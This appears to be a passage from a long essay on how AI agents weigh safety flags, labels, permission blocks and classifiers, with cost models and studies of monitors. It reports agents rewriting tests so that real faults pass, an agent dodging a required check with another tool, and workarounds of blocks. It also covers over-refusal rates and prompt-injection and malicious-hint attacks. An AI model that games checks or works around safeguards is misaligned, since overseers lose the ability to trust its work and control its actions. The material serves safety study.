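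AgentAbstain is only indirect evidence about safety annotations, because it often tests whether agents stop in response to missing details, contradictory instructions or broken tools rather than warnings. Software generated the tasks, but three people each reviewed 100 task pairs and judged 94 to 98% of them well designed.

### Whether the two failures trade off

If agents differed mainly in caution, those that refused more legitimate requests would do fewer dangerous things. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured both failures in 13 models, which used tools under a set of policies in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. An unsafe completion is one in which the agent does something the policy prohibits. Seven of the models show the pattern:

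| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Across all 13 models, those that complete more unsafe tasks also tend to refuse more legitimate ones (correlation 0.94). Mistral Large 3 has the highest rate of both, which suggests that it has trouble telling unsafe tasks from legitimate ones rather than that it is too cautious. Some comparisons do show a trade-off. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer unsafe tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra but refused more legitimate ones.

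BLINDSPOT also tested the models on permitted versions of the prohibited tasks, but some of its figures need explaining. Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of these tasks and needlessly refused 9%, which adds up to more than 100%, so the two rates can't be shares of the same set of conversations. For all 13 models, the over-refusal rate on these tasks was also exactly one percentage point below the general rate, which is more regular than real measurements usually are. Asif and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

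BLINDSPOT's results also conflict with those of ForesightSafety-SAGE, where Llama-3.3-70B behaved unsafely in more than 80% of episodes and Claude Haiku 4.5 in fewer than 10%. In BLINDSPOT, the figures are 7% for Llama and 41% for Claude. The two tests use different tasks and conversations of different lengths, but because they rank the models in opposite order, neither reliably predicts how a model will behave elsewhere.

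Other tests show neither the strong correlation nor a strong trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between the two failures across 21 models that answered single prompts. In AgentAbstain, the correlation between completing tasks correctly and stopping correctly was −0.25 across models and categories, which is a weak trade-off. Differences in caution therefore seem to explain only a small part of why some agents handle danger better than others, and an agent that often over-refuses may still be unsafe.

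### After a run of false alarms

People may respond less to an alarm after many false ones, but there seems to be no good experiment on whether an agent does the same within a single task. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, but it studied what agents carry over from one session to the next.

Each warning was a failing software test, which normally means that the code is wrong. In ten practice sessions, the code was right and the test was out of date, because the project's history showed that the developers had changed the code on purpose. The agent correctly updated the test. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In one, a function that should have returned 3,650, the number of days to keep certain records, returned zero. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem.

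In 3% of attempts without memory of the practice sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. This rose to 82% when the model had the notes it had written during those sessions. In one case, the fault was a permission check that gave an unknown user role the rights of an administrator. Five models with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 attempts, and in 30 of those the altered test passed only if the fault was present.

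The notes seem to have done more damage than the false alarms themselves. When Sonnet 5 had full transcripts of the practice sessions instead of its notes, it hid the fault in only 1% of attempts, although the transcripts contained the same ten false alarms. Transcripts didn't make Opus 4.7 worse either, but they raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 11% to 45%. In writing notes, the agents probably turned particular repairs into a general rule, such as "when a test disagrees, update the test", and then followed it without checking the code. If they had only learned that failing tests are usually out of date, notes and transcripts should have had similar effects. A single practice session raised the rate to 52% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54% for Sonnet 5.

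An agent that keeps notes on a scanner that raises too many false alarms could make the same mistake by writing "ignore this scanner," which is dangerous. With a note like "these ten flags were false because the database library separates input from commands," the agent knows what to check next time.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms, because the agents also practised a specific repair. The code was locked, so they could make the test pass only by changing it. A direct experiment would give an agent one long task with a series of false flags from the same scanner, followed by a true one with evidence that is just as easy to find. It would need several comparisons:

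- Different groups would see different numbers of false flags before the last one, such as 0, 10 and 50.
- Some agents would do the same amount of work without any earlier flags, because a long context could make an agent less careful by itself.
- For some agents the last flag would be false. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had become worse at distinguishing true flags from false ones or merely less cautious.
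- For others the last flag would come from a different scanner, to find out whether distrust spreads to an issuer that hasn't earned it.

The researchers should record both whether the agent stopped and whether it looked at the evidence. An agent that no longer opens the evidence after 50 false flags needs a different remedy from one that reads it and goes ahead anyway. The experiment would need about 200 runs in each group to reliably detect a drop from 90% to 80% in the share of true flags that agents act on.

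## When a label is evidence and when it is an order

A scanner's flag is evidence of a probable danger, and its weight depends on how often the scanner is right. An agent that has seen 50 false flags from a scanner can reasonably expect the 51st to be false too. It can't apply the same reasoning to a rule against deploying software without approval, even if the last 50 deployments were harmless. The rule is an order from someone entitled to give it, and it holds until that person lifts it or it expires.

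One way to tell evidence from an order is to imagine that the agent knew for certain that the case was harmless. A scanner's flag would then no longer matter, but an agent without permission to deploy would still lack it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the reason that an order creates "exclusionary". The person under the order doesn't weigh it against other considerations, because it is a reason not to act on that weighing.

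When a label is over-applied, it becomes weaker evidence, but an agent must still follow any order attached to it. Many labels are both evidence and an order. A "Highly Confidential" label is evidence that someone thought a file was sensitive, and a company's policy may also forbid sending files with that label to outsiders. Under such a policy, an agent has no permission to send the file to outsiders, even if it is right that the file is harmless.

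### Tool hints

The Model Context Protocol connects two kinds of program. A server offers tools, such as one that searches email or deletes files. A client is the application in which the agent runs, and it decides whether to ask the user before the agent uses a tool. The server's author can answer four yes-or-no questions about each tool, which the protocol calls hints:

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default if blank | What a client may do if "yes" |
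|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things | Yes | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems or people | Yes | Check the output for planted instructions |

The protocol's designers chose worst-case defaults for clients to use when they have no information about a tool, so the defaults are not evidence about the tool itself.

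The hints don't control what the tool does either. A malicious author can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The protocol therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

The Model Context Protocol blog describes a problem that rule raised for its designers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it, based on what it knows about the server.

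One reason to ignore the hints is that an attacker may have written them, and an error rate measured on honest servers doesn't apply to a server whose author wants to deceive the client. But a client often knows something about the author, which is a reason to weigh the hints. A company that runs its own servers can rely on their hints, and a client can also compare a hint with other signals. In practice, most clients give equal trust to every server the user chose to install.

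Both sides have a point, because some false hints do more damage than others. A false "destructive" hint causes an unnecessary confirmation, while a false "read-only" hint can remove the confirmation that would have saved the user's files. Attackers also have a strong reason to label harmful tools read-only. If they label all of them that way, while honest developers label half of their harmless tools read-only and leave the rest blank, the hint is twice as common on harmful tools as on harmless ones, so its presence doubles the odds that a tool is harmful.

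An agent can therefore take an unknown server's warnings seriously and ignore its reassurances. But users who see too many unnecessary confirmations stop reading them.

### Hint or contract

The protocol's maintainers suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint helps a client decide and is still useful if some authors get it wrong. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its proposer wants a contract, and something has to enforce it. For example, a company that must be sure a tool can't send data out should block the tool's network access.

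A hint can also trigger an order. Suppose a company requires agents to get approval before using any tool marked as destructive, and an agent has good evidence that one such tool only adds rows to a table. The agent can doubt the hint, but it still has to ask, because the policy depends on the mark. It should also tell whoever maintains the tool that the hint is wrong.

The policy's author may have had in mind a danger that no single call reveals. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three could read an attacker's calendar invitation, follow the instructions in it and send the attacker the user's private data. An email search tool may be harmless by itself but complete the set in a session that already has the other two. A company might therefore block all open-world tools once an agent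 has read private data. An agent that judges each call separately would find most of these blocks pointless.

### Challenging a secrecy marking

Government secrecy markings are orders, though they are often mistaken. Officials have many reasons to over-classify, so an official holding a description of a wedding marked "Confidential" may be almost certain that releasing it would do no harm, but still isn't allowed to give it to a reporter.

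Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, people with authorised access are encouraged and expected to challenge a marking they believe in good faith is wrong, and agencies must protect them from retribution. The implementing regulation requires a formal challenge to be in writing, but the challenge need only ask why the information is classified. The agency has 60 days to give a first response. If it hasn't responded within 120 days, the challenger can take the matter to an appeals panel drawn from several agencies. The information stays classified, and the holder must protect it, until someone with the authority to declassify it does so.

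Under the order, doubt has different consequences before and after a document is marked. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something should leave it unclassified. Once it is marked, a holder who doubts the marking may challenge it but may not disclose the document. The difference is partly justified because the holder may know only one document and can't tell what a foreign intelligence service could learn by combining it with others. A four-month delay is also easier to reverse than a disclosure.

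AI agents rarely have a procedure for raising doubts about a label. A developer who writes "NEVER edit the settings file" seldom says whom to ask about it, so the agent usually has to ask the user.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, such as a failed test or a denied permission, Anthropic asks it to watch for reasoning that conveniently lets it finish the task. Claude should also be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply to its case. It may report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting the safeguard.

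In the same document, Anthropic also treats over-caution as a real downside and criticises refusals that cite unlikely harms. The two passages are compatible if we distinguish evidence from orders. A model that refuses to discuss blowing up a balloon has misjudged the evidence and should correct its estimate of the danger. But when a model is denied permission, someone else has made the decision, and a better estimate doesn't change it.

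The constitution also covers labels that look like orders but come from people or programs without authority. If a user shares an email, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone gave approval, and check it if the consequences could be serious. Claude should also examine instructions that loosen its behaviour more closely than instructions that tighten it, just as a "read-only" label needs more checking than a "destructive" one.

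Even a genuine order has limits. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's unexplained restriction if the business plausibly has a legitimate reason for it. But no business can stop Claude from telling users what it can't help with, or from giving basic safety information when a life is at risk.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source. In the version from OpenAI (2025), "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first. Then come OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this ranking as fundamentally unchanged.

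The ranking is partly meant to reduce over-caution. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI places as many of its own instructions as possible at the guideline level. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. The level of each default shows how firmly OpenAI means it, which a developer's capital letters don't convey.

Under the 2025 version, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects the instruction is mistaken, and the model should typically ignore instructions that don't apply. A broad reading would let an agent drop any rule it considered over-applied. The 2026 revision makes that reading harder to defend. OpenAI now tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Mowshowitz, the model should also seek clarification when necessary,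 flag disagreements, and never get around a prohibition by delegating the action or doing it indirectly.

Another new rule addresses the temptation to set a safeguard aside because nothing seems real. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is a root rule, but OpenAI moved its general instruction to control and communicate side effects down to the user level, so a user can now explicitly waive that instruction.

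Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027 and that the company has asked for feedback. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

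The three companies agree on the main point, that doubting a boundary doesn't entitle a model to cross it. But these documents describe intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In the AgentAbstain tests, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a required check by using a different tool, which Anthropic asks it not to do.

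### When something blocks the agent

Claude Code's auto mode, in which software, rather than the user, approves most of the agent's actions, gives the agent both evidence and orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. One scans the text that tools return. If a web page seems to contain an attack, the check adds a warning and passes the page to the agent. That warning is evidence, so the agent should be suspicious of the page and return to the user's request, but it can still use the page's contents.

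The other check is a classifier that examines risky actions before they run and can block them. A block is an order, although it reaches the agent as a tool result, just like the page and its warning. Tool results have no authority under OpenAI's default ranking, but the classifier has some authority because Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gave it the job of approving actions in the user's place. To tell whether a message is an order, the agent has to know who set up the system that sent it and for what purpose, because the message's wording and how it arrives don't settle the question.

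According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

Most of the classifier's blocks could be mistaken even though it is accurate. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If an agent overstepped in one action in 1,000, then 10,000 actions would lead to about 8 correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistaken.

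An agent's confidence in its action is a poor reason to discount a block. An agent that treated the block as mere evidence would conclude that the action was probably fine, but it must already have thought so to try it. Its confidence is much the same in the 8 dangerous cases as in the 40 harmless ones. Anthropic's incident log consists of cases in which a model was overeager, such as one that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

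Anthropic tells a blocked agent to treat the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer path and not trying to work around the block. An action works around the block if it would do what the block was there to prevent. If a classifier stops an agent from overwriting a shared branch, the agent could push its work to a new branch and ask for a review, which leaves everyone else's work intact. Deleting the shared branch and creating it again would have the same effect as overwriting it. In one of Anthropic's examples of a workaround, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

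This approach looks more lenient than Microsoft's demand that a model fail the task, but the two conflict only if taking a safer path counts as a workaround. If every path to the goal would cause what the block was meant to prevent, the agent must stop under both policies.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the session before the classifier processes it, so that a persuasive agent can't use them to get something dangerous approved. The classifier does process the user's messages, so an agent that believes a block is mistaken should explain the action to the user and ask for explicit approval.

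After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. At an error rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 harmless actions, so mistaken blocks alone should trigger the 20-block limit only in a very long session. Before then, the agent usually has to retry only once after a mistaken block.

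AI systems can also read too much into a permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. One user's request to "clean up the PR" didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. An approval has a limited scope, and an earlier approval of something similar doesn't extend it.

### Hard cases

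An agent preparing a briefing for a customer finds a product description labelled "Confidential", but the same text is on the company's website. The label is now almost no evidence that the text is sensitive. Whether it is still an order not to share the text depends on who published it. If the company did, someone entitled to release the text has already done so, and the agent can quote the website. It shouldn't attach the labelled file, which might contain comments or unpublished prices. If a former employee leaked the text, the agent should leave it out, because nobody with authority has released it. US secrecy rules make the same distinction, since an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information.

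A label is harder to interpret when its origin is unknown. Suppose a user asks an agent to update the copyright year in every file of a project, and one file begins with "DO NOT EDIT: SECURITY CRITICAL". The project's history may show who added the line and why. If it doesn't, the agent can update the other files and ask the user about this one, which takes little effort. The agent should be much stricter with an anonymous line that grants permission, such as "security review complete, safe to merge", because anyone could have written it and an attacker would have a reason to.

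Anonymous prohibitions aren't always safe to obey either. In the OpenSec simulations, attackers planted fake security advisories and log entries. A note that forbids isolating a certain server might come from the server's owner or from an intruder using it. When obeying would have serious consequences, the agent should find out who could have written the note. If it can't, it should ask someone in charge.

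The last case is a stale rule. Whoever wrote "Don't change the payments code until the March migration is finished" already decided when the rule would end, so an agent that confirms in June that the migration is finished can edit the code. Secrecy markings work like this too, since officials are supposed to set a date or event for declassification.

"NEVER edit the settings file" has no such limit. The agent may suspect that the line was written in 2024 to address a weakness of an older model, and may well be right. But if the line is still in the developer's standing instructions, the developer is in effect repeating the order in every session, perhaps without having read it for two years. The agent should ask, or finish the rest of the task and report what it left undone. Under OpenAI's rules, a later contradictory instruction from the same developer would replace the line, but a user's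 request would not, because the developer ranks higher.

### Whether obedience entrenches bad labels

One argument against deference is that it makes the rules as a whole worse, even though it makes each decision safer. If agents obey every over-applied order, the people who issue the orders may never notice the problems they cause. The scanner team or the legal department sees no complaints or accidents, so it has no reason to remove anything and may well add more. People who ignore a silly rule at least make it obvious that the rule has failed.

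The usual reply is that an agent can obey the label and report the problem. It can do this better than most people, because it can record every block, attach the evidence that the action was harmless, and count how often each rule blocks harmless actions. An override gives the issuer less information, because it may go unnoticed, and if nothing goes wrong, the issuer can't tell whether the agent judged well or was lucky.

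Government secrecy suggests that the right to complain isn't enough. US officials have had a formal way to challenge markings since 1995, and over-classification is still common. A challenge takes effort and brings the challenger little benefit, while the official who over-classified faces no penalty. Effort doesn't deter agents, but an agent that files 40 separate complaints about 40 mistaken blocks is over-applying warnings itself, and people will stop reading them. One report that groups the 40 by rule and suggests an exception for each group is more likely to be read.

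Somebody also has to be responsible for answering. Auto mode's limit on blocks ensures that a person eventually reviews a session in which the agent and the classifier keep disagreeing, much as the 120-day deadline lets a challenger appeal above the agency. Developers could do the same for written rules by giving each one a named owner and a review date. If no owner answers, the objection is strong, and a user may reasonably decide to remove the rule or switch to another tool. That decision belongs to the user or the developer, who can be held responsible if the rule turns out to have mattered.

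## Choosing whether to proceed, check or stop

When a flag is only evidence, the agent can decide how to respond. It can merge the flagged change or hold it back, and often it can first run a quick check and act on the result. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be to merge a dangerous change or hold back a safe one, and how often the check is wrong.

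### The cost of each option

Let p be the chance that a change has a flaw, M the cost of shipping a flaw and F the cost of stopping a safe change. A check costs k, misses a share b of the flaws and wrongly stops a share a of the safe changes. The average costs are:

- proceed: p × M
- stop: (1 − p) × F
- check and follow the result: k + p × b × M + (1 − p) × a × F

Stopping a flawed change counts as free, because someone would have to fix it anyway.

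Suppose that shipping a flaw loses 10,000 minutes of work and stopping a safe change loses 60. A check takes 5 minutes, misses 10% of flaws and wrongly stops 5% of safe changes. If p is the chance of a flaw, checking loses 8 + 997p minutes on average, including the time lost to its errors. Checking loses the least time when p is between about 0.09% and 4.9%. The agent should proceed below that range and stop above it. If no check were available, the boundary between proceeding and stopping would be about 0.6%.

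The table applies these costs to two of the detectors from AWS's benchmark, with 2% of all changes flawed.

| Detector's verdict | Chance of a flaw | Proceed | Check | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, flag | 2.1% | 210 | **29** | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no flag | 0.24% | 24 | **10** | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, flag | 12% | 1,200 | 128 | **53** |
| GPT-5.4, no flag | 0.76% | 76 | **16** | 60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol flags almost every change, so the agent should check a change whether or not it is flagged. GPT-5.4 is more selective, so when it flags a change, the agent should stop instead of checking. Acting on GPT-5.4's flags lowers the average time lost per change from 28 minutes to 20.

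A flag can be informative and still not change the decision. With the direct prompt, changes that Claude Opus 5 flags have a 4.5% chance of a flaw, compared with 0.18% for changes it doesn't flag. Both figures are within the range where checking is the best option.

Doctors use the same reasoning to choose between treating a patient, testing first and doing neither. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In the scanner example, the agent should hold a change back if the chance of a flaw is above 0.6%. If the chance is 2.1%, passing the check lowers it to 0.2% and failing raises it to 28%, so the result determines whether the agent proceeds. If the chance is 12%, passing lowers it only to 1.4%, so the agent would hold the change back either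 way and shouldn't spend five minutes on the check.

Writing down estimates of the possible harms helps, even when they are rough. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues reviewed studies of when doctors would treat suspected tuberculosis without further tests (*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, 2023). Most doctors said they wouldn't treat below a probability of 20 to 50%, but thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the drugs were 2 to 3%. One possible reason is that doctors gave more weight to deaths caused by needless treatment than to deaths from untreated disease. An agent that stops because a risk feels too high, without estimating the harms, could be just as far off.

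### Changing one figure at a time

Changing one of the assumed figures can change the best choice. In each row below, only the named figure differs from the original example.

| Assumption | Checking is cheapest between | GPT-5.6 Sol: flag / no flag | GPT-5.4: flag / no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.09% and 4.9% | check / check | stop / check |
| A flaw costs 100,000 minutes | 0.009% and 0.52% | stop / check | stop / stop |
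| A check costs 30 minutes | 0.37% and 2.6% | check / proceed | stop / check |
| 0.2% of changes are flawed | 0.09% and 4.9% | check / proceed | check / proceed |

A flaw might do ten times as much harm because it irreversibly exposes customers' data. A check that misses 10% of flaws is then too unreliable for most changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's over-applied flag now affects the decision, because the few changes without it are safe enough for the agent to check rather than stop. If the agent could find a check that missed only 1% of flaws, the upper limit would return to 4.9%. When the harm is irreversible, an agent should therefore look for a better check before giving up on the task.

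Doctors' decisions show a similar shift. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable patients, testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, who are in more danger if a doctor wrongly withholds treatment, the range was 0.08% to 23%.

A longer check is worthwhile over a narrower range, and in this example a check that takes more than about 51 minutes is never worthwhile. If the check takes 30 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol hasn't flagged the change, the agent should merge it without checking.

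The base rate is often the least certain figure. If 0.2% of changes are flawed instead of 2%, the agent can merge any change unless both detectors flag it. An agent that is unsure of p can use its average estimate, because the expected time lost under each option is linear in p. It should also consider which mistake would be worse. If it estimates a 2% chance of a flaw and the true figure is 10%, checking loses 108 minutes on average, compared with 54 for stopping and 1,000 for proceeding.

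### What makes a check informative

The calculation assumes that the check is no more likely to be wrong about flagged changes than about others. As with a second flag, this is realistic only if the check uses information that the issuer did not use.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents that need approval to run commands. A command's text may not show what it does. For example, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a separate file of build instructions. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

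An AI approver that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the safe counterparts of dangerous tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the approver a short report of its effects, such as changed files. False blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%.

Predicting the effects from the command and the files it used reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It needed to observe what a command did to be confident that the command was harmless. Observing the effects took little time. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

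The report helps only if the approver can judge it. With a weaker model as approver, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A malicious tool might also detect the trial run, act harmlessly during it and cause harm later. The tests did not include this attack.

A language model can be unreliable at checking a scanner's warnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 200 real warnings about Android code, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Across three set-ups, the model correctly dismissed 123 to 127 of the 160 false alarms, but it also dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs. The set-up that dismissed only 11 was an agent instructed to be especially careful not to miss any.

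In one bug, the code appeared to limit a number to 16 before using it, but a large negative number could pass the check and then become 17 when the program stored it in a smaller format. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both dismissed the warning about it.

In Li and colleagues' own system, the model instead writes a small program that sets up the suspicious code, and a separate analysis tool works out whether any input could cause the error. With GPT-5.5, the system cleared 102 false alarms and dismissed none of the 40 bugs. Each warning took about 10 minutes and cost about $0.50.

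With the time losses from the scanner example, stopping at every one of these warnings would lose 48 minutes on average. The most careful GPT-5.5 set-up would lose at least 550, almost all of it from missed bugs, while the analysis tool would lose about 27. But 40 bugs are too few to show that the tool never misses. If its true miss rate were 7%, it would lose about 167 minutes, and stopping would lose less time.

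Agents should also check reassurances. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether code was vulnerable and gave them notes from a program analyser, some of them false. With false notes that a safeguard was present, the share of real vulnerabilities the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often looked for the safeguard and found it.

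Telling the models to treat the notes as unverified claims did not reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were wrong, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

### A fast filter and a second look

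The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking. If it would block an action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step. Anthropic measured the errors before and after the second look:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
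| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and the second from 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. The rise in misses is only about five actions, and with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The second look reviews only the actions that the filter stopped, so it can release some of them but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter let through. Sun and Yao point out the same limit for language models that review a scanner's findings, since they can't find more than the scanner did. A second look therefore can't reduce misses, and it adds one whenever it releases a dangerous action by mistake.

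Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and oversteps in 10 of them. The second look prevents about 810 mistaken blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile unless that action is more than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken block. If a mistaken block only leads to a one-minute retry, the missed action would have to do less than 13 hours of damage on average. The second look is probably worthwhile for everyday coding but not for a production database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

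Both stages have the same information, so the second stage's results show that more reasoning can help when the first judgement was hasty. The second stage kept about 89% of the dangerous actions blocked but only 5% of the harmless ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of about 19. But more reasoning can't make up for information missing from the text. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents in auto mode caused harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 6.9% when the trial run replaced the built-in classifier. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own might do better.

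Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier's input now shows whether there is any. The safety firm Apollo Research tested the improved version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

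A second look also works better on single cases than on groups. In Sun and Yao's test, a scanner had combined 91 detections into about 30 alerts, so dismissing an alert could discard real flaws along with false ones. The best method that judged whole alerts removed 43% of the false positives, and the full system caught 52% of the real attacks. Resending each request and judging it separately raised those figures to 48% and 62%. The study was small and used two applications built for security training.

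### Reversible and narrower actions

An agent can also reduce the harm a mistake would do. Suppose it releases a change to a few users first and can quickly withdraw it, which reduces the loss from a flaw from 10,000 minutes to 500. Checking then has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a flaw is between 1.8% and 49%. The agent can release any change that either detector leaves unflagged. When GPT-5.4 flags a change, the agent should check it instead of stopping.

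This works only if someone notices the problem in time and can undo it. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that showed the agent its file changes after each command and let the agent reverse them. The agent reversed nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. Undoing a command also can't help once an agent has sent a password to a stranger.

Anthropic's scale for grading harm takes into account how hard the harm is to undo. An overwritten scratch file scores 0, rows deleted from a production database score 7, and a leak of a company's entire source code scores 10. Before acting, an agent could similarly ask what it would take to restore the present state.

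Narrowing the action often avoids the danger and still finishes the task. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to update a database with a command that also deleted three tables. After the command was blocked, the agent backed up the database and ran only the update. In another, a deployment tool overwrote a source file, so the agent copied the files to their destination itself. In both cases, the reason given for the block helped the agent find a safer method.

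### Asking a person

A question is another kind of check, and its price is the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard rule from decision theory to it. In terms of costs, the rule is:

value of asking = cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after the answer

An agent should ask when the answer is expected to save more time than the interruption takes. Suppose a change has failed the check and has a 28% chance of a flaw. Stopping it wastes 43 minutes on average, so asking a colleague who is certain to know the answer is worthwhile if the interruption takes less time than that.

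Asking someone who approves almost everything doesn't help the agent decide whether to proceed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous cases. If the person asked would catch the same share, an approval lowers the chance of a flaw only from 28% to about 25%, and the agent should still stop.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal, so the agent kept asking for several rounds after a method with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. In tests that mixed these two tasks, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. When the penalty was 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. The agent was evidently still asking questions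 that weren't worth the penalty, perhaps because it relied on the model's own probability estimates, which were poor for medical diagnosis.

An agent that asks about every flag passes the overload on to its user. GPT-5.6 Sol would flag 9,263 of the 10,000 changes, and answering the questions at two minutes each would take more than 300 hours. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, avoid frequent requests much as Claude Code's users do, for example by turning off the restrictions. An agent that asks too often can therefore end up less supervised than one that asks rarely.

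OpenAI has a second agent answer most requests for approval. In one illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. After four of the rejections, the first agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. In a test with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions.

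OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* advises developers who see too many routine requests to "fix the boundary first" instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, they can let the agent write to a particular scratch folder. Similarly, when an agent keeps asking about one harmless pattern, a narrow exception for that pattern saves the user's attention for questions they might say no to.

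### Quitting when unsure

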